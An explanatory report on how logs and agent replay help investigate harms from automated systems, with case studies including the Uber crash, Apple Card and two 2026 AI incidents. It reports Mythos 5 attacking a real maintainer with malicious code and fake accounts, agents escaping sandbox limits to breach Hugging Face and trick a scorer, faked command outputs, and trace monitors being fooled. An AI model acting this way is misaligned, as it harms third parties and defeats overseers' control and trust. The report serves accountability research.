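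Most organisations already log something. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) identified the lack of traceable logs of AI systems' design and operation as a problem. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, and 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. These records may not be enough to reconstruct a decision, because the most common reason for keeping records was to monitor or improve performance (74%), and the contents ranged from usage logs to financial details. The participants came from an online survey platform and mostly had five years' experience or less, so the figures are only a rough guide.

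The survey also suggests that people change their behaviour when their work is recorded. Some participants said colleagues became more careful, but 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing them after the audit. An append-only log of edits would have exposed this by recording both the changes and their reversal.

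### How long logs last

A log can help reconstruct a decision only if the company still has it when someone complains. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend that developers of agents do something similar, keeping complete logs for an initial period and for longer if an incident needs investigation.

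Logs can help reconstruct a decision only if they still exist when somebody notices the harm. A user will probably notice within a month that an agent has wiped their computer, but may not notice that it chose an unsuitable pension. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest keeping logs for longer from the start when an agent helps with financial decisions, has access to people's accounts, or works in other settings where incidents are more likely or could be more serious.

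Both OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers contracts under which they stored no inputs or outputs unless the law required it. Such contracts protect confidential information, but the developer then has no record of them to give an investigator. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and argue that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce some incidents, such as deliberate misuse. A bank or hospital with such a contract can still log what it sends to the model and what comes back. It would have to start logging before the first incident, and the log would not include any reasoning that the developer hides from customers.

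## Can an AI agent's actions be replayed to find out why it did them?

Replay is a way to test which of an agent's steps led to a harm. An investigator runs the agent again from some point in its log:

1. Restore the state just before a step, including the agent's instructions, messages and earlier tool results.
2. Change one thing, such as the action the agent took or a document it had read.
3. Let the agent continue from there.
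4. Compare the outcome with the original one, over many runs if possible.

Replaying one of an agent's steps with one thing changed applies the but-for test to that step. A loan model needs only one rerun per change, but an agent makes new decisions after every change, and some of them might have come out differently even without the change. Investigators who replayed real incidents in 2026 still learned a good deal, mostly about what had not influenced the agent.

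### Obstacles to an exact repeat

One obstacle to replaying an agent's actions is the randomness in how a language model chooses words. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely word, but its text can still vary. Mahale cites a 2025 test by Thinking Machines Lab, which sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and then diverged.

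The cause was the changing load on the server. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it does the calculations. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may change too. With calculations that didn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. This works only if the hardware and software stay the same.

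In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) got exact repeats from a model that ran locally, handled one request at a time and used a fixed random seed. Investigators who depend on a company's shared servers usually can't arrange this. Shah therefore measures how often a replayed model chooses its original action and reports that rate with the results. Mahale also suggests replaying runs without changing anything, and disregarding any effect smaller than the variation seen in those replays.

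Web pages may also have changed since the original run. Investigators can give the agent the copies saved in the log, but once a step differs from the original run, the agent may open a page that nobody saved. Simulated tools prevent a replay from repeating real actions such as payments, but the agent might behave differently with real tools.

### Finding the step that mattered

Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and issues the refund. The log shows the refund being issued, but that step only carried out an earlier decision. Asking another language model to identify the responsible step from the log is unreliable. The best such method was right about 14% of the time on the Who&When benchmark.

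Shah's method instead intervenes on a step and runs the agent forward many times. There are five possible interventions:

- Draw the agent's action again from the same model, with everything before it unchanged.
- Force the agent to take a particular action.
- Replace the result that a tool returned.
- Edit the history that the agent sees.
- Switch to a different model from that step onwards.

The method relies mainly on redrawing. Suppose that redrawing the decision cuts the share of runs that end in a refund to 40%, while redrawing the refund call leaves it at 100%. This suggests that the decision led to the refund. But redrawing the earlier, harmless order lookup might also cut refunds to 40%, because the agent would then make its decision again. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference, here the decision, and calls it the point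 of commitment.

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes, such as sending a refund after both misreading the policy and skipping a check. Redrawing either step can prevent the refund, so each step appears fully responsible. To divide responsibility between such steps, Shah calculates Shapley values over the steps of the run. In an artificial example with two necessary mistakes and one irrelevant step, the mistakes received 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step about 0, for a total close to the correct figure of 0.91.

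These tests used artificial cases with known answers, and Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools. They show that the calculations work, but not how well the method finds causes in a deployed agent.

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several related methods, including CausalFlow, which replaces a step with a feasible alternative and checks whether the run then succeeds. This helps an engineer learn what repair would have worked. Redrawing is better for finding out whether the same agent could easily have acted differently.

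### Mahale's reply

Mahale uses Shah's five interventions but shows that redrawing can give an irrelevant step the same score as the decisive one. The demonstration is a chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step 0 is random and affects nothing.
- Step 1 is a retrieval, equally likely to return 0 or 1.
- Step 2 is random and affects nothing.
- Step 3 is a tool call that copies the result of step 1 nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise.

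The outcome is half of step 1 plus half of step 3. In the run under investigation, the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows how much the average outcome changes when an investigator redraws each step:

| Step | Fresh randomness afterwards | Original randomness afterwards | Later actions held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
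| 2: irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Shah's method uses fresh randomness, so if the investigator redraws step 0, step 1 also gets a new draw and comes out as 0 half the time. The average outcome falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing only step 1 gives the same average. Mahale proves that the two scores match on every run of this chain, so collecting more data would not separate them.

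Reusing the original random numbers at each later step solves this problem. Redrawing step 0 then changes nothing else, so its effect is exactly 0. Redrawing step 1 changes it to 0 half the time. Step 3 then copies that 0 and the outcome falls to 0, so the average effect of redrawing step 1 is −0.50.

But the decisive step can also show an effect of 0. On about one run in ten, the original random number makes step 3 reverse the result of the retrieval in step 1. If step 1 produced a 1, step 3 produced a 0, and the outcome was 0.5. Changing step 1 to 0 changes step 3 to 1, so the outcome is still 0.5. The two changes cancel out, although the retrieval directly supplies half of the outcome.

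An investigator could detect this by holding later actions fixed, which gives the retrieval an effect of size 0.25 even on those runs. But this forces the agent into unlikely behaviour. In the original run, step 3 copied a 1, and if the retrieval had been 0, step 3 would have produced a 1 only one time in ten.

Mahale gave the two routes to the outcome equal weight because that is the worst case for the method. The exact cancellation disappears when the weights are unequal, so "one run in ten" is specific to this example and is not an error rate for real agents.

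In 60 simulated runs of the chain, Shah's rule chose the tool call every time. The alternative, which chooses the step with the largest effect under the original randomness, picked the retrieval in 52. Mahale does not conclude that Shah is wrong. Shah's rule finds the point where the outcome was settled, and the alternative finds the step whose own action made the difference. Anyone who reports "the step that caused the failure" therefore has to say which they mean.

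Redrawing also can't detect the influence of a step that always comes out the same way. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, redrawing the call would never change anything, and the call's score would be 0. Mahale describes such a zero as the absence of a measurement. To study an agent that makes the same choice every time, an investigator has to change something else, such as the evidence the agent receives.

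Keeping the original randomness is harder in a real language model than in this chain. Once two versions of a run contain different text, the model assigns different probabilities to the next word, so the same random number may select different words. Mahale simulated probabilities that differed by 18%. The best technique still picked the same word 82% of the time, but simply reusing the random number did so between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on vocabulary size and the spread of the probabilities. Mahale has not repeated these simulations with a language model.

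Mahale also planned to test on a live system whether the figures that monitoring tools show for each step, such as its duration or the number of words generated, identify the steps that caused decisions. Mahale had no suitable system, so the paper contains only a plan for this test. A lender that files such figures as an explanation cannot cite the paper as support.

### The UK incident of July 2026

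The most detailed public use of replay concerns an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. UK AISI tested several models in 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

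In the most serious case, Mythos 5 wrongly treated a stranger's open-source software project as part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

The test conditions made the incident possible. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given these conditions. Some runs also had faulty instructions that forbade the use of the network needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs.

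The model could not have reached the maintainer without internet access, so nobody needed a replay to identify that access as a cause. It was harder to explain why the model went after a real person. In its reasoning trace, the model called the people it targeted "personas", as if the exercise's designers had invented them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes UK AISI's researchers as saying in August that they were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. If the false description explained the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model.

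### Replaying the attack with corrected evidence

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Agents on long tasks run out of room for their full history, so software periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading terms, for example changing "personas" to "people", and then applied up to 16 further edits. These indicated, among other things, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the task never mentioned the account, that it was not an authorised target and that an attack would affect real people.

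The researchers used each edited summary in two ways:

- They let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns. Another AI model invented realistic responses to its commands, based on the original logs, so nothing reached the internet.
- They separately asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise, without letting it resume the task.

Each model had 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no added edits to all 16. A run counted as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

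With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its conduct did not change, and with all 16 edits it still continued the attack in every observed run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done. With that section, the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

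The explicit instruction therefore worked most of the time, although with so few runs the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The researchers note that such an instruction would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's request, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary. The edited summary still contained the model's ranked list of next steps for the attack, so the experiment shows how Mythos 5 continued a plan already under way and is weaker evidence of whether it would have started one with the same facts.

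Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. The mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the others.

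This comparison excludes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it so often recognised that it was in a simulation. In 89% of runs in a broader test, it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. If a model attacks a target it has correctly identified as simulated, that is weak evidence about how it would treat a real person, although the attack may still break the rules of the task.

The broader test used 100 simulated exercises to check whether the original incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an unauthorised target in 60% of runs, so the behaviour was not a rare accident for that model. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32% of runs, and each of the other six models in 8% or fewer.

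The study has several limits:

- It covers only cybersecurity exercises, where the task itself calls for attacks.
- The traces and answers come from the models under investigation, so the researchers can't fully verify them.
- The replays used simulated tools, and some models noticed.
- Some models suspected that the broader test was measuring their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, so they might behave worse elsewhere.
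- The researchers lacked detailed information about how the companies trained the models, so they could offer only hypotheses about the origin of the behaviour.

Another weakness is that Anthropic's Opus 5 simulated the tools and classified the results, and was also one of the models tested. This matters less for the main finding about Mythos 5, because a few classification errors could not explain the difference between 25 out of 25 runs and 3 out of 25.

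### Anthropic's parallel analysis

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day, 23 October. The two organisations shared findings and some unredacted logs but wrote separate reports. UK AISI concentrated on replaying the most serious run and on its broader test. Anthropic examined that run and the eight others in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised action, out of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly guessed the evaluation computer's password in six of the eight, and in five it tried to manipulate AI systems that might review its code.

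Both analyses found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that Anthropic's newer models attacked much less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI says the newer models may have held back because they recognised the test. In UK AISI's broader test, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often.

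UK AISI's caution seems justified, because training and awareness of the test changed together and its experiments didn't separate them. Separating them would mean varying how strongly the same model suspects a test. In November, cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's documentation for its later Mythos 5.2 gave little or no estimate of how such awareness affected the model's behaviour.

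Each organisation also has an interest in how people explain the incident, since Anthropic trained the model and UK AISI ran the test with internet access on. UK AISI is giving the logs to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

### Replays of Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic had already used replay on other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In July 2026, it said that the models appeared to attack because they believed the targets were simulated, which is what they had written in their reasoning traces. It withdrew that explanation in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, published that September, after replaying the runs with edited evidence, rereading the traces and examining the models' internal activity. It wrote that it should not have made such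 strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The replays led to different conclusions about different models:

| Model | What the trace said | What the replays showed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The environment was simulated | Clearer signs that it was real made little difference until they were unambiguous |
| Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company but part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made attacks much less frequent |
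| An internal research model | It realised that the target was real and stopped | In most replays from other points, it continued the attack |

The research model's case shows why relying on one run is dangerous. Anthropic concluded that the model may have stopped by luck, even though its log looks like evidence that a safeguard worked.

Unambiguous evidence stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, while UK AISI's 16 edits did not. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the incidents, the edits and the model's instructions all differed. Anthropic's exercise had told the model that there was no internet access. But the results show that an investigator who presents the evidence in only one way could reach the wrong conclusion about whether evidence matters.

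### Reasoning traces as explanations

A reasoning trace explains an action only if it is faithful, meaning that the reasons in it are the ones that led to the action. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that investigators should not assume a trace is faithful.

Traces can leave out something that matters. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from tests of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, tools for examining its internal activity indicated that it suspected a test but didn't write this down. In UK AISI's replays, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, had traces that discussed harm to real people or systems. The other traces don't show whether the possibility of harm influenced the model's actions.

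The reasons that do appear can be biased. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave, when questioned, for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the date of 2026, which was correct. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on, and an early look at its reasoning traces found similar arguments.

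The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They argue that limited ability can't explain it, because Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. The model also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on. Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 of these runs. It judged that the new evidence pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and towards a link in only one. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because people who know the maintainer was real may be less likely to notice weak arguments for the correct answer.

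The replays show that correcting the evidence did not stop the attack, but they do not prove that the stated belief had no effect. Mythos 5 may have attacked regardless of whether it treated the maintainer as real, or it may have concluded again, while it worked, that the situation was simulated. Its answers under separate questioning can't settle this, because the model may reason differently when answering a question than when pursuing a task.

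Questioning a model afterwards can also produce unreliable answers. In 2025, Mayne and colleagues found that models were poor at stating the smallest change that would reverse their own predictions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. An investigator who asks only once may therefore get an answer that reflects the wording of the question.

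Many outsiders see only a summary of the agent's reasoning trace, written by another model. In UK AISI's replays, 15% to 45% of runs with summarised reasoning, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue the task. The researchers think the summarising model wrote these refusals. A reader could easily mistake one for the agent's own hesitation, so investigators need the original trace wherever the developer can supply it.

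Biased reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested monitors that read traces after a run and found that they would have missed its own Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

Traces are still useful for deciding what to test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without them, and some of their 16 edits directly addressed the model's arguments. With Opus 4.7, the trace also pointed to the right factor. It included the claim that the company was part of the exercise, and when Anthropic added evidence that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked much less often.

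## What have logs and explanations shown in real investigations?

Detailed public accounts describe the evidence in four cases: a fatal test drive, a lawsuit over another crash, complaints of sex discrimination and a break-in by AI agents. Investigators relied mostly on logs, company documents and statistics. None of the accounts describes anyone using an importance score or a formal counterfactual explanation as evidence, although two investigations tested what would have happened under different conditions.

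### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) completed its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), 20 months later. The NTSB investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal fault.

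Uber supplied most of the evidence. It gave investigators the driving system's data for the 39-minute trip, a playback of the events before the crash, video of the road and the operator, and a record of the tablet that the operator used to report problems. Investigators checked Uber's data on the car's speed and movement against Volvo's recording modules, and the two sources agreed. They had no such check on what Uber's software had perceived, because Volvo's modules didn't record it.

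The sensor data gave them this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two | None |
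| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and gradual slowdown |

The software first detected her from about 350 feet away, which left the car plenty of room to stop. It reported no faults during the trip. To understand why it didn't brake, investigators needed to know how Uber had designed it:

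- Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.
- It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- If avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, it held back for one second in case of a false alarm. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. If a collision was still unavoidable, the software was not designed to brake hard just to soften the impact.

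The records also contradicted the operator, who said she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet had recorded no interaction for the previous 19 minutes. Video showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for about five of the last six seconds. She had looked there 23 times in the last three minutes.

Investigators needed interviews and company records to help explain why Uber had relied so heavily on one person's attention. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers, although the company trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

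The investigation also included counterfactual tests, which changed the car's equipment or software instead of searching for the smallest change to its inputs. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

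Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, partly checked the results using a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. The log supports each step in the sequence, but it can't show which failure should be called the main cause. Disabling Volvo's automatic braking was probably also a cause under the but-for test.

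The report doesn't explain why the software misclassified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. A heat map of the sensor data might have suggested a reason. But Uber could fix the more serious fault without a heat map, by making the software keep an object's earlier positions even when its classification changed.

### The missing Tesla data

In 2019, a Tesla Model S hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the driver admitted he had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The victims' side sued Tesla over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and much of the case concerned whether the car's crash data still existed.

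Electrek (2025), in an article highly critical of Tesla, reports that the company had the data on its servers within minutes of the crash. When police asked for it, Tesla directed them to other data and later said the copy in the car's computer was corrupted. It told the plaintiffs that the data did not exist. According to The Spokesman-Review, Tesla later said in court that it had held the data all along. Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there.

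The plaintiffs found the data without Tesla's help. They obtained the car's computer hardware from the Florida Highway Patrol, and in late 2024 the court gave an outside expert access to it. TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent* describes how a hacker known as "greentheonly" worked on a forensic copy of the memory and found the crash data within minutes. The computer had marked the data for deletion but had not erased it. The hacker had warned the lawyers not to switch the computer on, because that could destroy evidence.

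In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the vehicle-safety expert Philip Koopman gives similar advice for any serious Tesla crash. He says nobody should touch the computer, and lawyers should document who has handled it. The data is difficult to extract because Tesla uses its own format.

The data showed that the car's software had registered the pedestrians. The hacker also used the data to make an annotated video. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* says the video showed the system planning a path straight through the parked truck. The video was one side's interpretation of the data. It suggested what the software had detected and planned, but the plaintiffs still had to prove that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly.

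Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies the plaintiffs' two main arguments about the design, that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the kinds of roads it was meant for and that its methods for keeping drivers attentive were inadequate. The first argument rests on the counterfactual that Autopilot would not have been available on an unsuitable road if Tesla had restricted it. A log helps show where the car was and whether Autopilot was on, but the jury also had to decide whether Tesla should have built in the restriction.

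On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla partly responsible and awarded more than $240 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm WSHB calls it the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable in a wrongful death case tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Tesla said it would appeal, and later that month asked the court to throw out the verdict.

Tesla's failure to produce the log became evidence about the company. Juries don't publish their reasons, so it is unclear how much of the punitive damages reflected the missing data rather than the crash.

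### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him far more credit than it offered his wife. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak made a similar complaint (Pixel Envy, *New York Department of Financial Services Finds Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate*). New York's financial regulator investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

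According to the regulator's press release, reprinted by MacDailyNews (2021), investigators reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman and Apple, interviewed witnesses and applicants, and analysed the data behind the bank's decisions on about 400,000 New York applicants.

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) looked for two kinds of discrimination in Apple Card lending. FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* describes these as disparate treatment, where a lender intentionally judges people by their sex, and disparate impact, where its decisions lead to unequal outcomes. The regulator found comparable outcomes for women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics" and no violation of fair lending law.

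An explanation of one couple's credit limits might have shown that the wife's shorter credit history lowered her limit, but it could not have shown whether Goldman treated her like a man with the same history.

However, matching applicants by credit history hides a disadvantage if some women have shorter histories because the family accounts were in their husbands' names. The head of the department acknowledged that disparities in access to credit continue nearly 50 years after Congress banned discrimination in lending.

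Better explanations might have prevented some of the complaints. According to Banking Dive, the regulator found that poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust in the decisions. Some applicants thought they should get the same offer as their spouse because they shared bank accounts or were authorised users of their spouse's credit card. From a counterfactual explanation, such an applicant could have learned that a longer record of borrowing in their own name would have led to a higher limit, if that was true. Goldman and Apple changed a rule that had made approved applicants wait six months before appealing their credit terms.

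### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test.

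Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the company reconstructed the attack from its side. After its monitoring software detected suspicious activity, language-model agents analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the resulting timeline: the first recovered action came on 9 July, the attackers reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. The log recorded the break-in in detail, but it could not show what task the attacking agents had been working on.

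The rest of the information came from OpenAI, whose technical report explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got around this restriction through Artifactory, a service that gave them software packages. They also used Artifactory as a message board.

Matching identifiers connected the two investigations. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face passwords or keys among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

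OpenAI could have acted on its records much earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents and their message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

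OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the alert on 27 June did reach people who could have acted. The new monitor may therefore matter less than OpenAI's new rule that staff who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

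### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders little information in the first week or so after it came forward. On 29 July, Forlini (2026) contrasted OpenAI's brief account with Hugging Face's much fuller one in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI agreed that day to let METR investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

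The investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts, with unedited reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. This evidence changed the likely explanation of why the agents attacked. Before METR's report, The Decoder had described the goal as stealing test solutions, and OpenAI's technical report also says the agents were looking for solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

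Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the secret code that would count as a correct answer, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the code without attacking anyone.

METR's evidence about the agents' motives is still uncertain. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most had expressed both. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and they rely on reasoning traces, which may not reflect the agents' actual reasoning.

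OpenAI's statistics support the idea that impossible tasks contributed to the attack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Rerunning the test without them would show more directly whether they caused the attack.

METR could not test the model that drove most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it ruled out the kind of replay that UK AISI used to investigate its own incident. OpenAI ran a related experiment in which it gave agents the system prompt and supporting software from its commercial products. It reports that this could reduce the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. The company calls the results preliminary. If it used a different model, they are also weaker evidence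 of what would have happened in July.

The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so METR had to estimate the times. Many transcripts were also missing some activity. In at least 96, agents had faked the results of commands. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The fakes that METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out more convincing ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two organisations were describing different logs.

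The investigators also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. People could not have read everything in the time available because the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The model made mistakes and sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code as a routine test. METR found no sign that the model lied, but said that METR might have missed any lies.

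### Control of the evidence

| Case | Main evidence | Who held it | How investigators got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Sensor data, video, company records | Uber, with some vehicle data in Volvo's modules | Uber supplied it to a federal investigation |
| Benavides | Crash data | Tesla, with another copy in the car | Court-approved access to the car's computer |
| Apple Card | Lending data and documents | Goldman Sachs and Apple | Regulator's investigation |
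| Hugging Face | Attack log, agent transcripts, message board | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Hugging Face had its own log; OpenAI chose to share its records |

In every case, the company whose system was under investigation held the most detailed evidence. A second source made it easier to challenge that company's account or fill its gaps. The car's memory contained data that Tesla had said did not exist, and Hugging Face could report an attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The Apple Card customers who complained had no comparable record. They knew their own credit limits but could not see how Goldman had treated 400,000 other people.

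Legal powers helped investigators and plaintiffs, but both still depended on the company involved. The NTSB needed Uber's data to learn what the car's software had perceived. In the Tesla case, the verdict came about six years after the crash, and the plaintiffs needed unusual technical help to find evidence that the company already had.

### Why nobody used importance scores

These investigators had little need for importance scores. The NTSB mainly wanted to know why a car that had detected someone didn't brake, and it found the answer in the design rules. New York's regulator was looking for a pattern across many applicants. OpenAI's agents took thousands of actions and had no fixed list of features to score. An importance score might have helped to explain the changing classifications in Tempe or a single Apple Card limit, but investigators would still have needed the other evidence.

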